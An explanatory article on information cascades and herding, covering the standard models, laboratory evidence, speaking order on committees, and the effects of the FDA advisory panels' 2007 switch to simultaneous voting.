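# How to prevent information cascades by collecting private judgments before a decision

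## What is an information cascade, and what would prevent one?

An information cascade occurs when people decide one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew, and reach a point where each does best to copy the earlier choices whatever her own evidence suggests. From then on, onlookers learn nothing from each new choice, so a long run of identical decisions can rest on the evidence of the first two or three people. If that evidence happened to be misleading, everyone after them is wrong too, even though the group as a whole had enough evidence to get the answer right.

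Economists explained how information cascades work in the early 1990s and have since found them in many settings. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, describes patients who refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them, and employers who read a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers said no. Committees and review panels run the same risk whenever their members give their views in turn. People have tried many ways to prevent cascades, from making the most junior member speak first to collecting written estimates before anyone talks. How much any of these can help depends on how a cascade starts.

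### How a cascade starts

A private signal is evidence about the right answer that only one person has, such as a test result or her own reading of a file. Signal precision is the probability that the signal points to the right answer. The public belief is the probability that an observer would assign to an answer after seeing everything said or done so far.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model. In its simplest form, people decide one at a time whether to approve or reject something. One choice is right, and before any evidence comes in, both are equally likely to be. Each person receives one signal, independent of everyone else's, which in this example has a 2/3 chance of being correct. She sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals, and she cares only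 about being right herself. The example also assumes that she follows her own signal when her evidence is evenly balanced.

Ada decides first. Her signal favours approval, so she approves, and everyone watching can infer her signal. Ben decides next. If his signal also favours approval, he approves. If it favours rejection, it cancels Ada's and leaves him at fifty-fifty, so he follows his own signal and rejects. Either way, his choice reveals his signal too.

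Cleo decides third. If Ada and Ben disagreed, their signals cancel and she is in the same position Ada was. If both approved, she knows of two signals for approval, and a contrary signal of her own would cancel only one of them, so she approves whatever her own signal is. Dev, who decides next, knows she would have approved either way, so he learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. The same is true of everyone after him, so once one answer leads by two, everyone who follows copies it.

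The arithmetic is easiest in log odds. The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and on this scale independent pieces of evidence add up. A signal of precision 2/3 doubles or halves the odds, so it adds or subtracts ln 2, about 0.69. After two approvals the public belief is 1.39, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Cleo's own signal can move her up to 8 to 1 (89%) or down to 2 to 1 (67%). Both are above even odds, so she approves either way, and the public belief stays at 80% from then on. An expert's signal of precision 80% has the same weight as two signals of precision 2/3.

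In each successive pair of people, both have correct signals with probability 4/9 and both have wrong ones with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, their signals conflict and the process starts again with the next pair. Right cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by four to one, and 20% of herds settle on the wrong answer, however long the line grows. On average, fewer than four people act on their own signals before the copying begins. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* gives a general formula that covers other ways of breaking ties. In the original 1992 version, an undecided person tosses a coin, so early choices reveal less about people's signals and the share of wrong herds rises to 29%. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching even a thousand predecessors in that version improves accuracy only slightly.

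The same people, with the same evidence, could instead pool their signals and go with the majority.

| Number of people | Chance that the last person in line is wrong | Chance that a majority of the pooled signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 7 | 21% | 17% |
| 11 | 20% | 12% |
| 21 | 20% | 6% |

With three people, the line and the pool are equally accurate, because Cleo effectively takes a majority of three signals. After that, the line stops gaining information, while the pool gains more with each added signal. The right-hand column is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises with each pair of members added and approaches certainty.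 If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes things worse. When twenty-one people vote in turn, a cascade removes the independence because most of them copy earlier votes.

The loss is greatest when individual evidence is weak. If each person's private evidence is right 60% of the time, people deciding in sequence end up settling on the wrong choice 31% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, they do so only about 1% of the time.

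Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions and with any finite set of possible signals, a cascade will almost certainly start eventually. Abhijit Banerjee published a related model in the same year, which the 2021 survey summarises. In his model, people look for the single right point on a continuous scale. Some have no signal, and those who have one cannot tell whether it is exactly right or pure noise. Being close earns nothing, so people who choose later copy an earlier choice exactly.

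The coarseness of the choices does matter, because a yes-or-no vote leaves out most of the detail in a person's belief. If Cleo had announced a probability instead, she would have said 89% or 67%, depending on her signal, and Dev could have inferred her signal from the number. According to the 2021 survey, cascades do not arise when actions respond to every small shift in belief.

### What people do in the laboratory

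Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first cascade experiment in 1997. Six people in turn guessed which of two states was the true one. Each had a private signal that was right two times in three, and each heard the earlier guesses. Goeree and colleagues tallied 45 of these sequences and found that 64% contained a cascade that held to the end and 27% contained one that broke. Hung and Plott replicated the finding in *Information Cascades* (2001). These results seemed to support the theory, but participants whose signal contradicted a cascade went against the crowd more than a quarter of the time, which strictly rational players would never do. Huck and Oechssler ran their own experiment, *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999), and found that the crude rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than rational updating did.

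Goeree and colleagues tested lines longer than six people, using 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each student received a signal that was correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9, and earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. Under the standard theory, practically every sequence should have settled into a single permanent cascade. Only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people did, and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. In the rest, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, between three and eight times per sequence on average.

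In 84% of the collapses, the person who broke the cascade held a private signal that contradicted the crowd, so the people after her had good reason to take notice. Cascades therefore drifted slowly towards the correct answer. After a break, more than 21% of wrong cascades turned into correct ones, while fewer than 6% of correct cascades turned into wrong ones. Still, nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer.

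Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, and make them more often when they expect to lose less by doing so. People expect to lose less by going against a crowd when their own signal disagrees with it, so even noisy choices provide some evidence about private signals, and public belief never completely stops changing. The model also fits the large effect of signal precision. Cascades lasted to the end in 5 of 172 sequences at precision 5/9 and in 20 of 150 at 6/9. In one extra session at 3/4, with 20 people in line, they lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences.

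Players in cascade experiments often stick with their own signal when following others would pay more. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and compared players' choices with those that would have paid best, given how the other players actually behaved. The average player contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, though she would have maximised her earnings by switching at even odds. In the working-paper version, when following others was the better choice, players earned 53% of what they could have, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

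That figure is probably too pessimistic. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis on 30,683 decisions, most of which Weizsäcker had also used. They used the true precision of the signals, which the players knew, instead of estimating it from the data as Weizsäcker had. They still found a bias, but a smaller one. Players switched once their own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of the best possible payoff.

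The bias towards one's own signal may also come from the experiment's design rather than from people. In the usual design, following others is the right choice for nearly everyone except those who guess early, so most possible errors involve relying too much on one's own signal. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, made participants choose between seeing a private signal and seeing the earlier guesses. Most erred by watching others too soon. They switched to the earlier guesses at the third position, although theory put the switch at the fourth, and other players' mistakes made even that too early.

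*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that people favor their own evidence even when they don't have to interpret anyone else's choices. Pairs of participants in Chennai estimated how many red balls an urn held, using both their own draws and their partner's. Their guesses responded 41% less to the partner's draws than to their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. Among 4,489 people online, the gap was 17%, and it nearly vanished when participants no longer had to click to produce their own draws. Some of the overweighting therefore looks real, and some seems to come from the effort of gathering the evidence, though its size depends heavily on the setting.

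Following a private signal in this situation is a mistake for the person who does it, but it helps those who choose after her, because they can learn from her choice. This is one reason pure cascades, in which nobody ever goes against the earlier choices, are uncommon in long lines of people with weak evidence. The 20% in the worked example is best read as a benchmark for what a line of perfect reasoners would lose.

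This is less reassuring for committees, because most are closer in size to Anderson and Holt's six than to a line of forty, and a group of six has little time to correct a wrong start. Strong signals also make cascades last, although those cascades are more often right. By the formula above, a perfect line is wrong 10% of the time when signals have a precision of 3/4.

Whether people can see each other's evidence also matters when the same people decide repeatedly. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 participants guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds. In each round, every participant got a new draw that had a 60% chance of matching the urn's colour. When participants saw everyone's draws and guesses, groups of eight did better than groups of four. When they saw only their own draws and the others' guesses, the larger groups did no better.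 Seeing others' guesses helped even participants who could see all the draws, mostly because they relied on those guesses when the draws were nearly balanced and hard to count.

### Where a procedure can intervene

People also copy for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish their account from a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which a manager imitates an earlier manager to gain a reputation for ability. The two kinds of copying look alike but call for different remedies. Cleo, who copies to learn, would happily reveal her signal if asked, but a manager who copies to look competent has a reason to hide a signal that disagrees, and may still hide it on a written form that bears her name. A cascade is also as fragile at the thousandth person as at the third, whereas conformity that comes from fear of punishment or a wish to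 fit in grows stronger as more people join. One contrary signal made public would cut the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the next person with a contrary signal would be back at even odds and would act on her own signal.

To prevent a cascade, a procedure can change the order in which people speak, what they see before they commit themselves, what earns them rewards, and what the group publishes.

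The order in which people decide matters because some have more precise signals than others. If someone with a clearly better signal goes first, the second person already does best to follow her, and the cascade rests on a single piece of evidence. She can overturn a cascade that others have started if she goes late. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggested that it may be better to hear people in order from least to most precise signal, though they could not easily see how that order would arise on its own.

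Hiding the early choices helps more. If Ada, Ben, Cleo and eight colleagues each write down an answer before hearing any other, all eleven answers carry information, and the majority is wrong 12% of the time instead of 20%. The drawback is that nobody can learn from the others before committing to an answer.

Rewards matter because people in the model gain by being right but not by revealing their private information. If the two people before Cleo approved and her own signal points the other way, she has a two-in-three chance of being right if she copies them and a one-in-three chance if she follows her signal. To get her to follow it, the group would have to pay more than twice as much for a correct dissent as for a correct agreement, and it would need a way to find out later who was correct.

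One way to prevent a lasting cascade is to publish people's private signals along with their choices. Even someone who copies earlier choices then adds her signal to the evidence everyone can see, and a long enough run of contrary signals will eventually lead later people to choose differently.

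## Should the junior members of a committee speak first?

Some courts have long used an anti-seniority rule, in which the least expert or most junior member speaks or votes first and the most senior goes last. This is close to the order that Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested, from the member with the least precise signal to the member with the most precise.

### The rule in courts

The Mishnah, a code of Jewish law from around 200 CE, applies the rule to capital trials. The judges gave their opinions starting from the side, where the younger judges sat, whereas in non-capital cases they started with the eldest. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.2*, the aim was to stop the eldest judge's opinion from swaying the youngest. The Tosefta, a companion collection translated in Danby's *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), gives the same reason. As further safeguards,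 capital cases had twenty-three judges instead of three, opened with the argument for acquittal, and required a majority of two to convict but only one to acquit.

The Talmud justifies the rule differently. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, quote a passage that reads Exodus 23:2 as a ban on speaking against the chief judge. A junior judge could therefore voice a different view only before the chief spoke. This justification is based on deference, and it would hold even if the judges learned nothing from each other.

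The US Army once used the same order. Under its 1916 code, members of a court martial voted "beginning with the junior in rank". In 1920, *The Articles of War* replaced this with a secret written ballot for verdicts, sentences and challenges to members. Junior-first voting remained only for some rulings during a trial, when a member objected and the court had to vote aloud. The Army had therefore stopped using the order for its gravest decisions, the only kind for which the Mishnah required it.

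US Supreme Court justices discuss each case in a private conference. According to vLex's encyclopedia entry *Conference*, they customarily spoke in order from most senior to most junior, then voted in the reverse order. The newest justice therefore voted first, but only after hearing all her seniors' opinions, so voting first could have done little to protect her from their influence. The justices later stopped holding a separate vote because their opening remarks already made their votes clear. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2018) describes the more recent practice, in which the Chief Justice gives his view and votes, and the others do the same in descending order of seniority. These votes are provisional, and under Chief Justice Warren Burger, at least one justice changed sides in more than a third of cases.

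Ottaviani and Sørensen used a mathematical model to test the argument for letting juniors speak first, and found that it often fails. The argument is that juniors who speak after an expert may only echo her, whereas an expert who speaks late can still overrule them, so starting with the juniors seems to collect everybody's evidence without any drawback.

### When an expert's opinion carries information

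In their model, a committee of experts advises a decision-maker on a yes-or-no question. As in the cascade model, both answers start out equally likely and each expert has one independent private signal. Everybody knows how precise each expert's signal is. The experts speak once each, aloud, in an order that the decision-maker chooses in advance, and none can prove what she saw. Each wants to look well informed when the truth comes out and does not care about the decision itself.

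An expert can be good, with a signal of precision g, or bad, with a lower precision b. Nobody, including the expert, knows which she is. If she is good with probability p, her signal has an expected precision of r = pg + (1 − p)b. If listeners take her statement at face value, they raise the probability that she is good to pg/r when she turns out to be right and lower it to p(1 − g)/(1 − r) when she turns out to be wrong. She therefore does best to name whichever answer she now thinks more likely, even if her own signal pointed the other way.

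Suppose an expert is equally likely to be good, with a private signal that is right 5/6 of the time, or bad, with one that is right half the time. On average, her signal is right 2/3 of the time. Her reputation is the probability that others assign to her being good. Being right would raise it from 50% to 62.5%, and being wrong would cut it to 25%. If the public belief that approval is right is 80% and her signal favours rejection, she still thinks approval is 67% likely to be right. Her expected reputation is 37.5% if she says "reject" and 50% if she says "approve", so she says "approve". Listeners know that she would have said so with either signal, so they learn nothing from it.

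In general, an expert of precision r speaks informatively only while the public belief in approval, q, lies between 1 − r and r, inclusive. This follows from Bayes' rule. A signal for rejection changes the odds of approval from q/(1 − q) to q/(1 − q) × (1 − r)/r, and the new odds favour rejection only if q is below r. Likewise, a signal for approval can reverse a belief in rejection only if q is above 1 − r. In log odds, her signal must be at least as large in magnitude as the public belief.

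This is exactly the point at which a cascade starts among people who care only about being right. When signals have two values, the results about speaking order therefore hold whether people copy to learn or to protect their reputations. These results describe the best case, because Ottaviani and Sørensen assume experts inform listeners whenever they can do so credibly. The model always has another equilibrium in which listeners ignore everyone and nobody has a reason to be informative.

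### A committee of four

Suppose that Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev now differ in expertise, with the precisions that Ottaviani and Sørensen use in their main example.

| Expert | Precision | Odds that the signal is right | Weight in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5/8 (62.5%) | 5 to 3 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 9/14 (64%) | 9 to 5 | 0.59 |
| Cleo | 25/34 (74%) | 25 to 9 | 1.02 |
| Dev | 5/6 (83%) | 5 to 1 | 1.61 |

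If only Ada, Ben and Cleo sit on the committee, letting the juniors speak first works perfectly. If Cleo speaks first, the public belief moves to 74% in her favour, and Ada and Ben will both echo her because neither of their signals alone can outweigh it. But if both of them disagree with her, the committee should overrule her, since their combined weight of 1.10 exceeds her 1.02, and it does so when they speak first. If Ada and Ben agree with each other, Cleo will echo them whatever her signal, but this does no harm because her signal could not have changed the decision.

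The rule no longer holds when Dev is added. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have signals for approval and Dev has one for rejection. The three approval signals have a combined weight of 2.12, against 1.61 for Dev's, so the committee should approve. The table shows the log odds of approval after each person speaks.

| Order | After one speaker | After two | After three | After four | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
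| Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dev | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.51 | Reject |
| Ada, Ben, Dev, Cleo | 0.51 | 1.10 | −0.51 | 0.51 | Approve |

In the junior-first order, Cleo speaks when the lead is 1.10, slightly more than her own weight. She would say "approve" with either signal, so her answer tells the others nothing about which one she has. Dev's signal is then strong enough to overturn Ada's and Ben's, because Cleo's is not counted. If Dev speaks before Cleo, he brings the belief back to a level where her answer depends on her signal, and she tips the decision to approval.

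Conflicts of this kind, including the mirror image in which Dev alone favours approval, arise about 8% of the time. In the junior-first order, the committee always ends up following Dev's signal. It is right 83.3% of the time, the same as if Dev had decided alone or had spoken first and silenced everyone else. Moving Cleo to the end raises its accuracy to 85.3%. The junior-first order loses this modest gain, which is all that the three other experts can contribute.

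Ottaviani and Sørensen used the example to modify the rule. Members still speak in order from least to most expert, but the committee sets aside anyone who might reach her turn when the belief is already outside the range in which she would reveal her signal. If there is only one such member, she speaks last. The committee then always reaches the decision that its pooled evidence supports, because a final speaker is uninformative only when her signal would not change the decision.

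The modified rule can also fail. If Dev's precision is lowered to 74.5%, he is only slightly better than Cleo and has less weight than Ada and Ben together. Then, when Ada and Ben agree, neither Cleo nor Dev can be informative, and the rule would set both aside. The order that works is Cleo, Dev, Ben, Ada, which is close to letting the seniors go first. Going from the most junior to the most senior would lower this committee's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the loss in the original example. With four experts, some order always recovers the right decision, but which one depends on their exact precisions.

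### Why larger committees do worse

Five experts of similar ability may have no good speaking order. If any three of them outweigh any two, the pooled evidence favours the answer that most of their private signals support. But once the first two speakers agree, their combined evidence outweighs any single colleague's, so the other three will echo them even if all three have signals for the opposite answer. Choosing each speaker based on what the committee has already heard does not help, because any remaining expert would also echo the first two.

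Equally expert people who decide one after another lose evidence in the same way, and larger groups lose more. Reordering them changes nothing, and the junior-first rule still fails when their expertise differs slightly. Speaking order therefore helps least in a large panel of equally qualified experts, which has the most information to lose. It makes no difference in a committee where one member outweighs all the others combined, because she always decides.

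More surprisingly, better experts can make a committee worse. Suppose a fifth member, Eli, joins and the weights are now 0.40 for Ada, 0.401 for Ben, 0.50 for Cleo, 0.61 for Dev and 0.70 for Eli, which correspond to precisions between 60% and 67%. The order Dev, Eli, Ben, Cleo, Ada then always leads to the right decision. If Dev and Eli disagree and Ben sides with Eli, the lead is 0.491, just small enough for Cleo's own judgment to outweigh it.

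Now suppose Ada and Ben each improve by less than half a percentage point, to weights of 0.42 and 0.419. The lead in the same situation becomes 0.509, and Cleo can no longer be informative, nor can Ada. If Cleo's and Ada's signals both agree with Dev's, the committee still follows Eli and Ben, even though the other three have much more evidence between them. Other speaking orders lose information elsewhere, and even with the best of them, the committee is right about half a percentage point less often than before Ada and Ben improved. Since the two improvements together made the committee less accurate, at least one of them must have lowered its accuracy.

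The loss in this example is small and depends on a near-tie between members, but the mechanism is more general. A stronger early speaker adds her own extra evidence but may cause the group to lose someone else's. For the same reason, it is better for one person to hold all the evidence. Two experts of precision 2/3 are right only 67% of the time as a pair, whereas a single expert with their combined weight would be right 80% of the time.

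Ottaviani and Sørensen also found five-person committees in which, under every successful order, someone in the middle sometimes adds no information. A stronger expert then speaks and moves the committee's belief back to a range where the others' private information can affect what they say. A chair who tried to postpone all copying for as long as possible would choose the wrong order for such a committee.

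### Which assumptions matter

Whether the committee starts from even odds matters a good deal. Suppose that Ada and Dev, with their original precisions of 62.5% and 83%, are the only experts, and that the application looks 80% likely to deserve approval before either speaks. If Ada goes first, she says "approve" whatever her signal, because it is too weak to outweigh the initial belief. If Dev then reports a signal for rejection, the belief falls to 44% and the committee rejects. If Dev goes first with the same signal, the belief falls to 44% before Ada speaks. Her signal can now change her recommendation, and a signal for approval raises the belief to 57%, so the committee uses both signals when the senior member speaks first.

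In *Information aggregation and the order of speech in debates*, a thesis on two experts who care only about their careers, Demirbaş concluded more broadly that letting the more expert one speak first generally gathered more useful information than the anti-seniority rule. Letting the two choose when to speak did better than either fixed order. Many committees are closer to Ada and Dev's situation than to an even start, because an application that reaches an expert panel has usually passed some screening.

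The model also assumes that everyone knows how precise each expert is. Courts rank their members by age or length of service, which may have little to do with who has the best evidence in a particular case. On a panel reviewing a clinical trial, a young statistician may have the most precise signal about whether the trial measured what it was supposed to, and an anti-seniority rule would have her speak before older members who know less. A chair could rank members by their expertise on each question, but anyone would find it hard to tell Cleo's 74% from Dev's 83%.

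Whether experts report their signals also depends on what they want and what they know about their own ability. An expert who cared only about the committee's decision and wanted the same outcome as the decision-maker would always report her signal. An expert who knows she is good will also report hers, even when it contradicts the prevailing view, while one who knows she is bad will sometimes hide hers. Dissent therefore suggests that the dissenter has strong evidence. Partisans can help too. If the prevailing view already favours approval, a known opponent may still be credible when a neutral expert no longer is, provided her bias is not too strong. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention the British House of Commons, where the Speaker calls on members from each side in turn.

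Finally, the losses depend on experts copying as soon as the odds favour it. In the four-person example, if Cleo's signal had favoured rejection, it would have had a 52% chance of being wrong after Ada and Ben had spoken, so in the model she abandons it. The average player in the cascade experiments gave up her own signal only at clearly worse odds than that. She would have reported it honestly, and the junior-first order would have worked. But those players had no professional reputation to lose, so real committee members may give in sooner.

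### Speaking order on FDA panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether to approve new drugs and medical devices. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied the panel that reviews heart and circulatory devices, using transcripts of meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which members split over whether to approve a device. Where members sat determined when they spoke and, if they voted in turn, when they voted.

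Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority (P < 0.001). This held both when members voted in turn (P = 0.0058) and when they all voted at once, though the evidence for the latter was weaker (P = 0.045). When members voted in turn, those who voted later were also more often in the minority (P = 0.018).

A simple cascade would produce the opposite pattern, in which the minority would be people who voted early. Copying also cannot explain the result for simultaneous voting, since there were no earlier votes to copy. Something in the discussion or the choice of seats must explain that result.

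In his MIT thesis, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, Broniatowski (2010) suggested that early speakers frame the discussion. He used software to analyse the language of 37 meetings of the same panel and mapped who took up whose topics. Members of the minority asked their questions later than members of the majority, and their colleagues were less likely to take up the subjects they raised. A late speaker with a real concern may find that the panel has already decided which issues matter.

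However, the chair chose the order of questions, and the choice was not random. Broniatowski also found that members from the same medical specialty tended to use similar language, and that members who used similar language tended to vote alike. If chairs called first on the specialists closest to the device, later speakers might have disagreed because of their training rather than their place in the order. These explanations are hard to tell apart using transcripts alone.

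Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous meetings because they needed a minority to study, so their sample would miss any complete cascade. They compared votes with seats, not with how the devices later performed, so their results cannot show whether late dissenters were right more often than the majority. They also did not compare junior-first panels with senior-first ones.

Even so, the result for simultaneous votes matters to anyone choosing a speaking order. The FDA has since changed how its panels vote, but changing only the vote leaves the order of discussion as it was. Similarly, the Supreme Court's junior justices voted first, but only after hearing everyone else. A rule that junior members go first would have to cover the questions and opening remarks to have much effect. A good test would assign seats at random, keep the unanimous meetings in the sample, and compare each panel's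 advice with the device's later safety record.

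## Is it better to vote at the same time than in turn?

In the summer of 2007, the FDA switched its advisory committees from voting in turn to voting at the same time. Every committee switched at once, and the FDA publishes full transcripts, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes under each rule. Unanimous votes became much rarer afterward. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop came from members no longer copying each other, and the evidence that the committees' advice improved is weaker than it first appears.

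### What the FDA changed

Under the old rule, the chair chose someone to start and the vote went round the table. Each member voted aloud, often with a few words of explanation, before the next one spoke. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a transcript in which the member who had to open a vote on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

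Under the new rule, members finish their discussion and then vote at the same time. At first they voted by raising their hands, and they switched to electronic voting in 2009. After the count, each member states her vote for the record and can explain it.

The FDA gave its reasons for simultaneous voting in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). It worried that members might follow a trend in the earlier votes, perhaps without noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. It also worried that a remark halfway through a vote could change how later members understood the question. It cited Banerjee's model of herding and a 2007 paper by Steven Callander that models voters who want to back the winner as well as choose well.

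The FDA ruled out secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, add that critics suspected some members of favouring companies that paid them, and that open votes at least let the public check for this. Members vote at the same time, so they can't copy each other's votes, but they still have to defend unpopular ones in public.

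Members sometimes admitted that others had swayed them. In 2003, one member thought everyone should answer no to a safety question about the lung drug Ariflo, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

Voting aloud also led to similar votes being treated differently. In 2006, a committee voted 8 to 7, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Celebrex to be safe for children with arthritis. Four of the seven yes votes applied only to short-term use. A fifth member asked about voting the same way, but the chair insisted on a plain yes or no, and the member voted no. Urfalino and Costa point out that if the chair had insisted on this with all five, the result could have been 12 to 3 against.

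The reform therefore ended both voting in turn and the vagueness of spoken votes. But a member who says "a mild yes" reveals more about her belief than one who presses a button. In 1992, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, considered a scale from one to nine for these votes, but found it "too novel and formalistic" to recommend. After the reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4%, perhaps because members could no longer hedge aloud.

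### How many votes were copies?

Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes cast from 1996 to 2014 on 813 questions about drugs. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously.

A committee may be unanimous because its members copied each other or because the evidence was clear. To distinguish between these, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, all members start with the same prior probability that yes is the right answer, and each has a private signal. A member votes yes if she is sure enough that yes is right, and some members need more convincing than others. Some learn only from their private signal, while others also learn from the votes they have heard. A herd vote is one that a member would have cast the other way if she had not heard the earlier votes.

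Each of these features affects the votes differently. A question that gets mostly yes votes probably started with a high prior. If members often agree even when they vote simultaneously, their signals must be precise. A member who votes no on almost everything is probably cautious. The simultaneous votes help to estimate these features because nobody could copy. The order of votes under the old rule then shows how much copying took place. Suppose twelve similar members split nine to three. If they vote independently, the three noes can fall anywhere in the order. If some members copy, a no becomes less likely after a run of yeses.

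Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of members took earlier votes into account and about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often agreed with a member's own evidence or were too evenly split to outweigh it. Members' own evidence was also fairly good, pointing the right way about 80% of the time. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to consider earlier votes (55% against 38%).

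In a committee of twelve, 9% of the votes is about one vote, which is enough to turn an 11 to 1 result into a unanimous one. In simulations with these estimates, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25% with an even prior, and from 28.5% to 42.6% with a prior of 80% in favour.

Newham and Midjord also simulated how often an observer who saw all the votes and knew the voting rule would reach the right answer. The observer was right more often when members voted simultaneously. The advantage of simultaneous voting was largest when members had weak evidence, and it grew when they naively treated each earlier vote as an independent opinion.

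These results depend on a model in which members' signals are independent given the truth, but real members had heard the same presentations and talked for most of a day. The evidence on voting position is also mixed. In Newham and Midjord's data, when members voted in turn, each later seat made a member about 0.2 percentage points more likely to match the vote just before hers. Under simultaneous voting the figure was slightly below zero, and the difference between the two rules was only weakly significant (P < 0.1). Broniatowski and Magee found that late voters on the heart-device panel were more often in the minority. Although the two studies used different committees and measures, their results are hard to reconcile.

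### Did members discuss the drugs differently?

Chan and Markou argue in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the rule worked mainly by changing the discussion before the vote. They studied 1,091 votes on drugs and devices from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or from 44.5% to 32.1% after they adjusted for differences between meetings. Many of these meetings are also in Newham and Midjord's data, so this is not independent confirmation.

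Their argument starts with the effort of finding out what other people know. Asking questions can be awkward, and groups tend to dwell on facts that everyone already has. A member who will hear her colleagues' votes before casting her own can avoid asking. If everyone votes at once, the discussion is her last chance to learn what the others think, so she has more reason to ask.

To measure how broad each discussion was, Chan and Markou used software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with similar meanings close together. They measured how widely the words in each transcript were spread. After 2007 the spread grew by about 3.3% per dimension on average. Members also shared speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions that named another member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

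Committees with broader discussions were less often unanimous. Chan and Markou estimate that broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the adjusted fall in unanimity. The remaining effect of the rule, which would include any reduction in copying, was not statistically significant.

That is weak evidence against copying. The remaining effect is nearly half of the total effect, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a small rise in unanimity to a fall larger than the total effect. The vocabulary measure is also indirect, because a wider range of words doesn't necessarily mean that members revealed things only they knew. Something else, such as harder applications, could have both broadened the discussion and divided the vote.

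The two studies disagree about the size of the copying effect. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, copying alone raises unanimity by 14 to 17 percentage points, which is most of the 19-point gap in their data. Chan and Markou's estimates leave about 6 points for all factors other than discussion, including copying. Newham and Midjord assume that members had equally good information under both rules. If simultaneous voting also improved the discussion, they may have attributed some of that effect to copying.

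In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) offer some evidence that discussion matters. They modelled FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 and found that halving or removing the time for deliberation would generally make recommendations much less accurate. But almost all of these meetings took place after the switch to simultaneous voting, so the study can't show that the voting rule improved the discussion.

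The disagreement affects when a chair should announce the rule. If simultaneous voting only stops copying, she could announce it just before the vote and still get the full benefit. But if it also makes members ask more questions, they need to know about it before the discussion starts. Announcing it at the beginning is safer and has no drawback.

### Did the advice improve?

A false consensus can mislead the FDA, although fewer unanimous votes are not better in themselves. According to Chan and Markou, the agency follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones.

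Chan and Markou checked what later happened to 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted withdrawals for safety or lack of efficacy, and boxed warnings, the most serious safety warnings the FDA requires on drug labels.

| Outcome | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
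| First boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning after approval | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, a difference that could easily be chance, so they had not simply become stricter.

There were too few withdrawals to show much about the rule's effect. If the rule made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The gap in first boxed warnings is too large to attribute to chance, but something other than the rule could explain it.

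A drug that the FDA approved in 2000 had many more years for problems to emerge than one approved in 2015. Chan and Markou accounted for this with a Cox model, which compares drugs that have been on the market for the same length of time. The rate of first boxed warnings was still 94% lower under simultaneous voting. The differences in withdrawals and stronger warnings were not significant, and the estimated rate of stronger warnings was higher under simultaneous voting.

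It is hard to believe that a voting rule caused a 94% reduction. If only about one vote in eleven was a copy, ending the copying would have reversed few recommendations. The estimate is probably unstable, because it rests on only twenty warnings and the model adjusts for over a dozen features of the meetings.

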